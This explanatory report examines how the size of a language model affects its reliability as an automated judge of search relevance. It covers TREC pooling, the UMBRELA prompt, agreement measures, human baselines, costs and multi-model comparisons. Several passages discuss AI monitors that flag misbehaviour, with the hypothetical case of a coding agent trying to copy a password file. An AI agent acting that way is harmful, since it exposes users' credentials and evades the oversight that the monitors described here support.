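# How model scale affects the reliability of automated relevance judgments and monitoring

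## What do automated judges do, and what does model scale mean?

An LLM judge is a large language model that labels, scores or compares items in place of a person. Search companies use such judges to grade search results. AI developers use them to grade other models' answers, and to monitor AI systems as they run and flag misbehaviour. Language models come in many sizes, and a small one can cost a hundredth as much per word as the largest from the same company, so anyone setting up a judge has to decide how large a model the job needs. Search evaluation is a good place to study that choice, because people have graded search results by hand for decades and the automated grades can be compared with theirs.

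### One query and one passage

Someone types "what is the daily life of thai people" into a search engine. A search system returns a passage about the Thai flag, which explains what the red and white stripes stand for. A grader now has to give the passage a relevance label, a number from 0 to 3:

- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the query
- 1: it seems related but does not answer the query
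- 2: it holds some answer, though an unclear one or one buried in other material
- 3: it is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer

The pair comes from the 2019 edition of TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, a yearly evaluation of search systems organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The human assessor gave the passage a 3, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, gave it a 0. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) side with the model in *UMBRELA*. That seems right, since the colours of a flag don't describe anyone's daily life. Researchers in this field use human grades as the reference, but those grades also contain mistakes.

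### How a test collection turns labels into a leaderboard

Researchers collect relevance labels to build a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and the labels themselves. Each label records how relevant a document is to a query. Researchers can then use the collection to score any search system without recruiting new users each time.

There are far more documents than people can read. The 2024 retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track at TREC, a contest for systems that find passages and write answers from them, used about 113.5 million passages and 301 queries. The standard solution is pooling. Each team submits one or more runs, where a run is the ranked results that one system returns for all the queries. For each query, the organisers merge the top results from every run and remove duplicates, and assessors grade only this pool. Passages outside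 it usually count as irrelevant. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure for the 2024 track, where the organisers took the top 20 passages from each of 77 runs. That could have produced 1,540 passages per query, but the systems found many of the same ones, so the pool averaged 332 on the queries that people graded entirely by hand.

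*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) reports that one task at the eighth TREC, with 50 queries and 129 systems, required assessing more than 86,000 documents, which took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000.

The labels are then combined into a score, commonly nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results). Each result's grade is divided by the base-2 logarithm of (rank + 1), so the full grade counts at rank 1, about 63% of it at rank 2, and half at rank 3. The sum over ten results is then divided by the sum for the best possible ordering of the graded passages, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Some versions give high grades disproportionately more weight.

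Suppose the pool for the Thai query has only two passages graded above 0: the flag passage, with a human grade of 3, and an invented passage about a morning at a Bangkok market, with a grade of 2. System X ranks the flag passage first and the market passage second. This is the ideal order, so X scores 1. System Y ranks the market passage first, an irrelevant passage second and the flag passage third. It gets 2 points at rank 1 and half of 3 at rank 3, for a total of 3.5. The ideal total is 3 + 2 × 0.63 = 4.26, so Y scores about 0.82. If GPT-4o's grade of 0 for the flag passage is used instead, Y scores higher than X.

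| System | Top three results | nDCG@10, human grade for the flag | nDCG@10, GPT-4o's grade for the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | flag, market, irrelevant | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Y | market, irrelevant, flag | 0.82 | 1.00 |

A run's final score is its average over all queries, and the leaderboard ranks runs by that score. The 2019 collection that contains the Thai query has 43 graded queries, so the disputed label changes the gap between the final scores of X and Y by only about 0.013.

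### How a prompt replaces the assessor

An LLM judge takes over the grading, and the rest of the procedure stays the same. UMBRELA, an open-source tool from the University of Waterloo and Microsoft, is a convenient example because its whole prompt is public. It reproduces a method that Thomas, Spielman and colleagues developed at Microsoft for the Bing search engine and described in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (2024).

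The software inserts a query and a passage into a fixed template and sends the result to the model. The template opens with the four grades, described in almost the same words that NIST gave its human assessors. For borderline cases, an added instruction assigns 1 to a passage that is somewhat on the topic, 2 to one that has something very important but also extra material, and 3 only to one that deals entirely with the topic.

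After giving the query and the passage, the prompt instructs the model to consider the intent behind the search, which for the Thai query might be curiosity about work, meals and family. The model is then to measure how well the passage matches a likely intent (a sub-score called M) and how trustworthy the passage is (T), and to weigh these to reach an overall whole-number score (O). It must reply with only a fixed label followed by the overall score, without any reasoning. A program reads the number and stores it where the assessor's grade would otherwise go.

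The sub-questions seem to matter a good deal, even though nobody uses M or T afterwards. Thomas and colleagues switched five features of the prompt on and off in all 32 combinations and compared the labels with those of TREC assessors. Asking for the sub-scores raised Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, by 0.21 on average, far more than any other feature. Telling the model that it was a search quality rater lowered kappa slightly. The sub-questions may help less in UMBRELA if the model does no reasoning before it replies. In the Microsoft experiments the model printed M and T before the overall score, but UMBRELA's output format has room only for the final score, so such a model never writes the intermediate steps down.

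Prompt wording also affects the judgments. Thomas and colleagues paraphrased their best prompt 42 times and saw kappa range from 0.50 to 0.72 with the same model and the same documents. Nothing in the wording showed in advance which paraphrases would do well. If a small judge and a large one are compared on a single prompt, a modest gap between them could therefore come from the phrasing.

For the 2024 RAG track, the prompt's developers also dropped the instruction on borderline cases and loosened the top grade, so that a passage dedicated to the query can earn a 3 with a partial answer. Others have since given the same task to different models, as in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025).

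### How the practice spread

Bing, an early adopter, has used LLM labels alongside expert human labellers for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. Its engineers report that GPT-4 with a well-chosen prompt was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, at a twentieth of the cost, while Microsoft's own employees were 24% more accurate than the crowd. They measured accuracy against feedback from the people who had made the searches, which is a better standard than a third party's opinion. Outsiders could not repeat the comparison because the prompt and the data were private.

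The academic pilots came in January and February 2023. Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT, regrade 10,828 query–passage pairs from a 2021 TREC track. This cost $111.90, or about one cent per label, compared with 25 cents for a human label in a similar task. The same system came out best under both the human and the automated labels. The researchers still did not recommend full automation, and they published arguments for and against it. Their main objection was that a language model is not a human user, and search quality ultimately means usefulness to human users.

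TREC tried the method at scale in 2024. NIST's assessors graded 27 queries entirely by hand, while UMBRELA graded all 301, and on the 27 shared queries the 77 runs ranked in much the same order under both sets of labels. In 2025 the organisers replaced short queries with requests of several sentences, and the human assessors began grading passages from 0 to 4 according to how many parts of the request each covered. The organisers also made relevance judging a task in its own right, for which teams could enter their own automated judges (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*). By the time the track ran again in 2026, judging had also become a component of the contestants' systems. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) lists an ensemble of judges among the parts of its entry.

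### Averages, discards and single cases

In all these examples, people average the labels to find out which search system is better, so no single label decides the result. An error like the one on the Thai flag has little effect on the comparison as long as other errors do not push the average in the same direction.

A judge can also work as a screener, which discards most items so that a person or a more expensive model sees only the rest. For some queries in the 2024 RAG track, UMBRELA removed every passage it graded 0 before the assessors began, which cut their pools by roughly 40%. If the flag passage had been in one of those pools, no assessor would have seen it, and nobody could have corrected the label. Wrongly discarding an item is worse than wrongly keeping one, because the reader never sees a discarded item but loses only some time on an unnecessary one.

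A monitor reads an AI system's outputs, actions or reasoning and flags misbehaviour. For example, it might read a coding agent's commands and raise an alarm when the agent tries to copy a password file. Each decision matters individually, because if the monitor misses a harmful action, correct verdicts on other actions do not undo the harm. If it raises too many false alarms, the people who answer them will stop looking closely. A model could therefore be good enough to rank search systems but still be a poor monitor, even with the same error rate in both jobs.

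### Four things that "bigger" can mean

A "bigger" judge usually means one with more parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. More parameters require more memory and, in a conventional "dense" model, more arithmetic for every token (a piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word). Some providers charge more for larger models. For models without their own price, Fireworks AI's *Serverless Pricing* listed rates in 2026 of $0.10 per million tokens below 4 billion parameters, $0.20 from 4 to 16 billion, and $0.90 above that.

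For many recent models, cost no longer follows total size. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks but processes each token with only a few of them, so its active parameters, the ones used for a given token, are a fraction of the total. The name Qwen3 VL 30B A3B refers to 30 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also a mixture of experts, has 117 billion parameters in total, according to Microsoft's model catalogue. Although it is almost four times as large as the Qwen model, Fireworks AI charged the same for both, $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Both cost less than a dense model of 20 billion parameters at the standard rate. Whether a mixture-of-experts model counts as a small judge depends on whether size means total or active parameters.

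A model's generation and training are separate from its size. A small model from 2026 has had newer data and better training methods than a large one from 2023, and may well be the better judge. These factors are hard to isolate in the early studies. Thomas and colleagues got better agreement with people than Faggioli and colleagues had, and gave a more capable model and a longer, more carefully built prompt as likely reasons, but their comparison cannot separate the two. Size is even harder to isolate in commercial models, because companies often sell them under tier names and don't publish parameter counts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes that model as suited to cost-sensitive, high-volume work and roughly equivalent to the earlier "nano" tier, which indicates its place in the product range but little about its size.

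Finally, a model can do more or less reasoning per item. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort for a single model, from low to max. The parameters stay the same, but at higher levels the model may write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI notes that higher effort can raise the total cost because the model uses more tokens, even though the price per token doesn't change.

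In this report, "model scale" means the number of parameters in a model. The cleanest way to study its effect is to compare models of different sizes from one open-weight family (models that anyone can download), using the same prompt and reasoning settings. Comparing a company's cheapest and most expensive products can help a buyer choose between them, but it is weak evidence about the effect of size because the products differ in several other ways.

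### What the difference costs

In autumn 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, then its largest tier, a hundred times the $0.10 and $0.50 it charged for GPT-6 Luna, its smallest. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*), eight times the $1 and $5 it charges for Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic, *Pricing*). These ratios change quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80% but kept the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, the top version, the same (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026).

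The 86,000 documents cost $15,000 to grade by hand. At 1,000 tokens of input and 10 of output per document, GPT-6 Luna would grade them all for about $9 and GPT-6 Astra for about $900. If each model also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning per document, the costs would rise to about $52 and $5,200. So even with reasoning, the small model would cost far less than the large model without it.

A test collection is built only once, so even the larger sums are affordable, but monitoring is a continuing expense. A million tokens of output from GPT-6 Astra cost $50. If a second copy of Astra reads them once as a monitor, that adds $10, or 20%, excluding the cost of the monitor's own output. If Luna reads them instead, that adds $0.10.

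## How is a judge's agreement with people measured?

In a hypothetical example, people label 300 of 1,000 query–passage pairs relevant and the other 700 irrelevant. Two judges then label the same pairs. Both agree with people on 240 of the 300 relevant pairs, but Judge A also labels 140 of the irrelevant pairs relevant, and Judge B labels 420 of them relevant.

| | People say relevant (300) | People say irrelevant (700) |
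|---|---|---|
| Judge A says relevant | 240 | 140 |
| Judge A says irrelevant | 60 | 560 |
| Judge B says relevant | 240 | 420 |
| Judge B says irrelevant | 60 | 280 |

Several measures turn such a table into a single number, and they can give very different impressions of the same judge.

### Relevant or not

Accuracy is the share of all labels that match the human ones. It is (240 + 560) / 1,000 = 0.80 for Judge A and (240 + 280) / 1,000 = 0.52 for Judge B. A judge with no skill can still have high accuracy. For example, one that called every pair irrelevant would match people on 700 pairs and score 0.70, well above Judge B.

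Two rates separate the two kinds of error. The true positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of relevant items that the judge flags, which is 240 / 300 = 0.8 for both judges. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of irrelevant items that the judge flags, which is 140 / 700 = 0.2 for A and 420 / 700 = 0.6 for B. The judge's discrimination, which statisticians call Youden's J, is TPR minus FPR. It is 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B, and 0 for any judge that guesses or gives every item the same label.

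Precision is the share of items the judge flags that people also call relevant. It is 240 / 380 = 0.63 for A and 240 / 660 = 0.36 for B.

Cohen's kappa, the usual measure in papers on relevance labels, corrects accuracy for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would match if each kept their own proportion of "relevant" labels but assigned them at random. People call 30% of the pairs relevant and Judge A calls 38% relevant, so by chance both would say "relevant" on 0.30 × 0.38 = 11.4% of pairs and "irrelevant" on 0.70 × 0.62 = 43.4%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.548, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.548) / (1 − 0.548), or about 0.56. The same calculation gives a kappa of about 0.15 for Judge B and exactly 0 for the judge that calls everything irrelevant.

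### When relevant items are rare

Suppose the same two judges, with the same TPR and FPR, now label collections with other shares of relevant pairs.

| Share relevant | Judge | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 50% | B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 30% | A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 30% | B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
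| 3% | A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 3% | B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

When 3% of pairs are relevant, Judge A has the same kappa that Judge B had at 30%, although it is still just as good at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. This happens because there are now 970 irrelevant pairs, so a false positive rate of 0.2 produces 194 false positives, compared with only 24 true positives. Kappas are therefore hard to compare between collections with different shares of relevant items. If a paper also reports TPR and FPR, readers can calculate what kappa would be at another share.

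Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by discrimination for this reason. (Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and 1 − FPR, so it ranks judges in the same order as discrimination.) In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 model responses broke a safety policy. One judge caught 63 of the violations with 133 false alarms, and another caught 47 with 69 false alarms. The second judge had higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) but lower discrimination (0.49 against 0.61). In 75% of 100,000 simulated contests among three judges, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that best ordered five AI models. The figure for plain accuracy was 67.5%.

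Their argument for discrimination is strong for comparing systems, because the difference a judge measures between two systems' rates equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's discrimination. The argument is weaker for monitoring, because discrimination gives the miss rate and the false alarm rate equal weight. In the safety example, the first judge caught 16 more violations but also raised 64 more false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful a missed violation is.

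Collot and colleagues also object that correcting for chance makes no sense when the true answers are known. The objection holds for a test set with settled answers, but in search the reference is usually one person's opinion. Kappa fits that case better because it treats the two labellers alike.

### Four grades

Researchers who need only two categories usually merge grades 2 and 3 into "relevant" and grades 0 and 1 into "irrelevant". Before merging, Judge A's 1,000 labels could have looked like this.

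| People's grade | Judge A: 0 | Judge A: 1 | Judge A: 2 | Judge A: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (450 pairs) | 280 | 130 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 (250 pairs) | 50 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 2 (200 pairs) | 10 | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| 3 (100 pairs) | 0 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Only 520 of the 1,000 labels match exactly, and kappa is 0.33. Of the 480 mismatches, 280 are between grades 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and merging each pair into one grade removes them. The remaining 200 are the 60 misses and 140 false positives in the first table, and kappa rises to 0.56. Merging also raises chance agreement from 0.29 to 0.55, so kappa rises less than the raw match rate does.

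Real judges also agree more with people when grades are merged. In the GPT-3.5 pilot by Faggioli and colleagues, the model matched the assessors' exact grade on 47% of the pairs and their merged label on 70%. Kappa was 0.26 on merged labels and about 0.22 on four grades, the latter calculated from their counts. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* reports that GPT-4o's kappa on the 2019 TREC collection was 0.36 with four grades and 0.50 with two. Kappa was higher with two grades for all five models on all three collections.

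Plain kappa treats a 0 graded as a 3 the same as a 0 graded as a 1. The simplest measure that accounts for the size of the error is mean absolute error, the average distance between the judge's grade and the person's, which is 0.55 of a grade for Judge A. Keeping the signs gives the mean error, which is +0.21 for Judge A because it tends to give higher grades than the person. The mean error can be small even when the mean absolute error is large, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts, who graded legal documents from 0 to 2. With a simple prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a mean error of only 0.08 but a mean absolute error of 0.46, so it was often wrong in both directions.

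Krippendorff's alpha combines the size of errors with a correction for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The version of alpha for ordered grades weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the two grades, and that distance grows with the number of labels that lie between them. Judge A's alpha is 0.67, twice its plain kappa, because most of its errors are only one grade wide. A weighted kappa that penalises each error by the square of the grade difference is 0.68. The same thousand labels therefore have a kappa of 0.33, 0.56 or 0.68, depending on whether the analyst keeps the four grades, merges them, or weights the errors. Anyone comparing kappas across papers has to check which kind each paper reports.

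The choice of agreement statistic and label scale can change which models fall within the range of agreement between people. In *On the Use of LLMs for Relevance Labelling*, Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with three prompts each on passages from the 2021 and 2022 TREC tracks. Most of the more capable models fell within that range when agreement was measured by kappa on merged labels, but only GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so with every prompt when it was measured by alpha on four grades.

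### Comparing leaderboards

Agreement on leaderboards needs different measures because it compares rankings of runs. Suppose the 1,000 pairs come from the pooled results of five runs, and people's labels rank the runs R1, R2, R3, R4, R5. Judge A's labels swap only R1 and R2, while Judge B's swap only R4 and R5.

Kendall's tau looks at every pair of runs and checks whether both leaderboards place the two in the same order:

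tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Five runs make ten pairs. Each judge reverses one of them, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8 for both. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + tau) / 2, so a tau of 0.9 means 95% of pairs are in the same order. The 77 runs of the 2024 RAG track make 2,926 pairs, so a tau of 0.9 would still leave about 146 reversed.

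Spearman's rho uses the distance that each run moves:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank changes) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of runs. Each judge moves two runs by one place, so rho is 1 − 12 / 120 = 0.9. Squaring gives large moves more weight. If R1 fell to last place and the others each moved up one, tau would be 0.2 and rho would be 0.

Neither measure distinguishes Judge A's mistake from Judge B's, although most readers of a leaderboard care more about who is first than about who is last. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives the top more weight:

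RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p × A₂ + p² × A₃ + …)

A₁ is the share of runs the two leaderboards have in common in first place, A₂ is the share in the top two, and so on. The constant p, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the weights decrease. With p = 0.9, and counting agreement below fifth place as complete, Judge A's leaderboard scores 0.90 and Judge B's scores 0.98. Judge B's leaderboard is better here even though its labels are much worse, which can happen because a leaderboard is based on averages.

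Tau also depends on which runs are compared. If five weak runs are added, and people and both judges place them at the bottom in the same order, there are 45 pairs with one reversal, so tau rises from 0.8 to 0.96 with no improvement in the judging. For this reason, Alaofi and colleagues warn against carrying a reference value of tau from one test collection to another. Tau also varies with the metric used to rank the systems. In the Brazilian study, some automated labels gave a tau above 0.90 when the researchers ranked 15 systems by nDCG@10, but agreement was less reliable when they used precision or recall over the first ten results.

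### How well people agree with one another

People who grade the same passages also disagree with each other, so a judge's agreement with people should be compared with people's agreement with one another. The classic study of that agreement is *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), by Ellen Voorhees of NIST. For topics from the fourth TREC, two additional assessors independently judged a sample of the documents that the original assessor had judged; NIST used 14 assessors in all. The overlap between two assessors, meaning the documents both called relevant divided by those at least one did, was a little over 0.4. Voorhees then built alternative sets of labels by choosing one of the three assessors for each topic, and compared how the TREC runs ranked under each set. With 48 topics there are 3⁴⁸ possible sets, so the study used a sample.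 NIST reports a mean tau of 0.938 between the rankings. Voorhees concluded that comparisons of systems are stable even when the judgments differ substantially, although the systems' absolute scores did change with the assessor.

A separate team, led by Gordon Cormack at the University of Waterloo, made a second set of labels for the sixth TREC. These labels had a kappa of 0.52 with the official ones on two grades, and the two sets gave a tau of about 0.90. On this basis, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, suggest a minimum tau of 0.9 for automated labels. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it comes from one set of runs, and tau depends on the runs.

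Cormack's figure is one of three baselines that Alaofi and colleagues used for their nine models. The second comes from William Hersh's team, whose judges assessed medical references and had experience of the task but no expertise in the topics. The third, from Damessie and colleagues, is a range of agreement among crowd workers and laboratory participants who had neither task experience nor topic expertise. The three baselines differ in document length and in the kind of judge, so a claim that a model is "within the human range" on web passages compares it with people who read other material.

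*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) made a more direct comparison possible by repeating Voorhees's experiment on the 2019 TREC collection, the one with the Thai query. Eight retrieval researchers regraded the passages, with two assigned to each query. Agreement was much lower than in the older studies. With four grades, kappa was 0.19 to 0.27 between the new annotators and 0.11 to 0.19 in comparisons that included the original NIST grades. With two grades, the corresponding ranges were 0.34 to 0.47 and 0.28 to 0.31. The leaderboards still agreed, with a tau of 0.88 to 0.90, a rho of about 0.97 and an RBO of 0.89 to 0.90.

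Much of the disagreement came from the queries, which are short and come without a description of what the searcher wants. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" (dysarthria is a speech disorder), one annotator imagined a patient's sibling wondering what the future held. The other annotator rejected nearly every passage, having imagined a reader who knew the medical terms and wanted only the link between the two conditions. Both readings are reasonable, but the resulting mismatches lower kappa just as annotator errors would.

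Agreement between people was higher in other recent studies. The four Brazilian auditors had worked on the collection they were judging, and their weighted kappas ranged from 0.55 to 0.73, but they were unanimous on only 54% of the pairs. On 18%, at least one auditor chose the lowest grade while another chose the highest. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), three annotators who judged whether images matched captions had kappas of 0.64 to 0.68 on two categories. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which concerns the accuracy of written answers, reports a human baseline of 0.80. People seem to agree more when a task defines more precisely what counts as correct.

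### What "human-level agreement" means

A judge reaches human-level agreement when it matches people about as well as they match one another. GPT-4o seems to exceed that level on the 2019 collection, where its kappa with the NIST grades was 0.36 on a four-grade scale, versus 0.11 to 0.19 in the human comparisons. But the new annotators were academics rather than NIST assessors, and they regraded only a sample of the irrelevant passages, on which people tend to agree most. The NIST grades had also been public for years before GPT-4o appeared, so the model may have seen some of them in training. A fair test would use new queries and have the model and the people label the same items from the same instructions.

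A judge's measured agreement also depends on whether it is compared with individual annotators or with their majority vote. A majority vote removes some of each person's errors, so it is usually easier to agree with than a single person is. In the image study, the kappa of 0.65 between OpenAI's o3 model and the majority vote is therefore not directly comparable to the annotators' 0.64 to 0.68 with each other. *Judge's Verdict* avoids this problem by computing the judge's kappa with each of three people separately, then expressing the average as a distance from the human-to-human mean, in standard deviations. That standard deviation is very uncertain, though, because three people form only three pairs.

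A model and a human assessor can have the same kappa but make different kinds of errors. When some assessors are strict and others generous, their disagreements partly cancel out, whereas a single model has the same biases on every item. In experiments by Alaofi and colleagues, GPT-4 with a bare prompt labelled 53% of the passages relevant, compared with 33% for people, yet its kappa was competitive with agreement between people. If a model's biases favour one kind of search system, more labels from the same model will not correct the leaderboard.

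Human agreement is not a ceiling on quality either. Voorhees treated 65% precision at 65% recall as a practical upper limit for search systems because one assessor's labels matched another's about that well, and *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) found almost the same figures with other assessors. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, point out that document-review systems have done considerably better. Those systems learn from an assessor's feedback as they go, so they can pick up that person's reading of the topic, which a second assessor has no access to. Parry and colleagues are suspicious of such success on an old test collection. When they turned their annotators' grades into rankings and scored these with the NIST labels, the nDCG@10 was about 0.81. The best search systems already reach 0.78 to 0.80, and a system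 that scored much higher might only have learned the original assessors' preferences. The same suspicion applies to a judge whose kappa is far higher than other people's.

A judge could also be better than the people it is compared with, and kappa would not show it. Faggioli and colleagues note that when human labels are the standard, every departure from them counts as an error, even when the human was wrong. GPT-4o's grade of 0 for the flag passage lowered its measured agreement.

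### Labels, leaderboards and alarms

When the labels themselves will be used, for instance to train a search engine, kappa is a reasonable summary of agreement for two categories, and alpha or weighted kappa is reasonable for ordered grades. A report should compare the result with the same measure for two people labeling the same items. It should also include the judge's mean error, because none of the agreement measures shows whether a judge is too generous or too strict.

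Tau suits a leaderboard, with RBO or a similar measure if the decision is about the top few runs. It also helps to check which runs moved, because a tau of 0.9 could come from many swaps between near-equal runs, which matter little, or from one good run falling a long way. In the Brazilian study, the automated leaderboards were sometimes closer to the reference than one auditor's leaderboard was, even though the reference included each auditor's grades. The models' weighted kappas with people were only 0.32 to 0.53, so label agreement would have been a poor guide to how well the models ranked the systems.

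Evaluating a screener or monitor requires separate TPR and FPR figures. Judges A and B have kappas of 0.56 and 0.15, but as screeners they both lose 60 relevant pairs. They differ in how many pairs they leave to read at the next stage, 380 for A and 660 for B. For a monitor, the share of bad items in real use matters more than the share in the test set. Suppose Judge A monitors 100,000 actions by an AI system, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 80 of them, misses 20, and raises 19,980 false alarms. Its accuracy is still 0.80, but only about one alarm in 250 is real.

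## Do larger models label relevance more as people do?

Larger models usually do label relevance more as people do. In comparisons of a small and a large model from the same developer, the large one nearly always agrees better with people on individual labels, especially on the four-grade scale. The leaderboards built from those labels improve much less. It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from size, because the small models in the main studies often also differed from the large ones in age, training and ability to follow the prompt. The models in those studies date from 2024 or earlier, and tests from 2026 found that some models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agree with people about as well as a 70-billion-parameter model from 2024.

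### One prompt, five models

The simplest test keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. Naghmeh Farzi and Laura Dietz did this with the UMBRELA prompt in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* They took GPT-4o's results from the original UMBRELA paper and ran four more models themselves: DeepSeek V3, a large open-weight mixture-of-experts model; LLaMA-3.3-70B and LLaMA-3-8B, dense models from Meta with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters; and FLAN-T5-large, a 2022 Google model with 783 million parameters.

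Each model labelled passages from three collections of TREC's Deep Learning track (DL), which is also the source of the Thai query. Each cell below gives the results for DL 2019, DL 2020 and DL 2023, in that order.

| Model | Kappa, four grades | Kappa, two grades | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.361 / 0.351 / 0.308 | 0.499 / 0.450 / 0.418 | 0.893 / 0.943 / 0.911 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.360 / 0.358 / 0.262 | 0.518 / 0.426 / 0.371 | 0.898 / 0.940 / 0.929 |
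| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.266 / 0.247 / 0.233 | 0.447 / 0.344 / 0.391 | 0.869 / 0.911 / 0.946 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.108 / 0.115 / 0.187 | 0.244 / 0.187 / 0.315 | 0.894 / 0.870 / 0.931 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.050 / 0.036 / 0.062 | 0.292 / 0.231 / 0.209 | 0.862 / 0.717 / 0.868 |

On DL 2023, four-grade kappa falls from 0.308 for GPT-4o to 0.062 for FLAN-T5-large, which is hardly better than chance. Tau falls only from 0.911 to 0.868. The collection's 35 systems make 595 pairs, so GPT-4o's labels put about 26 pairs in the wrong order and FLAN-T5-large's labels about 39.

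The exception is DL 2020, where FLAN-T5-large has a tau of 0.717. This means it reverses about 242 of the 1,711 pairs of systems, compared with about 49 for GPT-4o. This was hard to predict from its kappa of 0.036, which was only slightly lower than its 0.050 on DL 2019, where it ranked the systems reasonably well.

Larger models don't always do better on the other measures. With two relevance grades, FLAN-T5-large agrees with people more than LLaMA-3-8B does on two of the three collections, despite having a tenth of the parameters. LLaMA-3-8B produces a better leaderboard than LLaMA-3.3-70B on DL 2019, and both produce a better one than GPT-4o on DL 2023.

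Farzi and Dietz conclude that anyone who wants labels as training data should use a large model, while a smaller one may be enough for ranking systems. The table supports that advice, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of size. GPT-4o's size is not public, and the other models come from three developers. The two Meta models make the closest comparison. Four-grade kappa is higher for the larger one by 0.16 on DL 2019, 0.13 on DL 2020 and 0.05 on DL 2023. But the larger model is also a later version (3.3 rather than 3), so better training may account for part of the difference.

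### Agreement and cost across nine models

Alaofi and colleagues chose nine models: a smaller, cheaper one and a larger, more expensive one from each of four providers, plus GPT-4o. The models labelled 4,222 passages for 129 queries under three prompts. The basic prompt gives only the grading scale and asks for a number. The rationale prompt asks the model to explain its reasoning before grading. The utility prompt adapts the Bing method. The table shows kappa on two grades.

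| Provider | Model | Basic | Rationale | Utility | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude-3 Haiku (smaller) | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Anthropic | Claude-3 Opus (larger) | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Cohere | Command-R (smaller) | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Cohere | Command-R+ (larger) | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Meta | LLaMA3 8B (smaller) | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
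| Meta | LLaMA3 70B (larger) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5-turbo (smaller) | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 (larger) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.02 |

The larger model scores higher in all twelve comparisons (four pairs of models, each tested with three prompts), by between 0.06 and 0.31. It also scores higher in all twelve on Krippendorff's alpha with four grades. This is stronger evidence for an effect of size than the five-model study, because each comparison holds the developer and the prompt constant.

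However, the choice of developer matters about as much as model size. LLaMA3 8B beats Command-R+, the larger Cohere model, with two of the three prompts. LLaMA3 8B with its best prompt also beats LLaMA3 70B with the 70B model's worst prompt.

Alaofi and colleagues found that agreement rose roughly in line with the logarithm of cost, so each tenfold increase in spending raised agreement by about the same amount. With the basic prompt and at mid-2024 prices, LLaMA3 70B labelled all the passages for $2.63 with a kappa of 0.37, while GPT-4 cost $29.49 and reached 0.47. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4 at less than half the cost, so price was a poor guide to quality even among models on sale at the same time.

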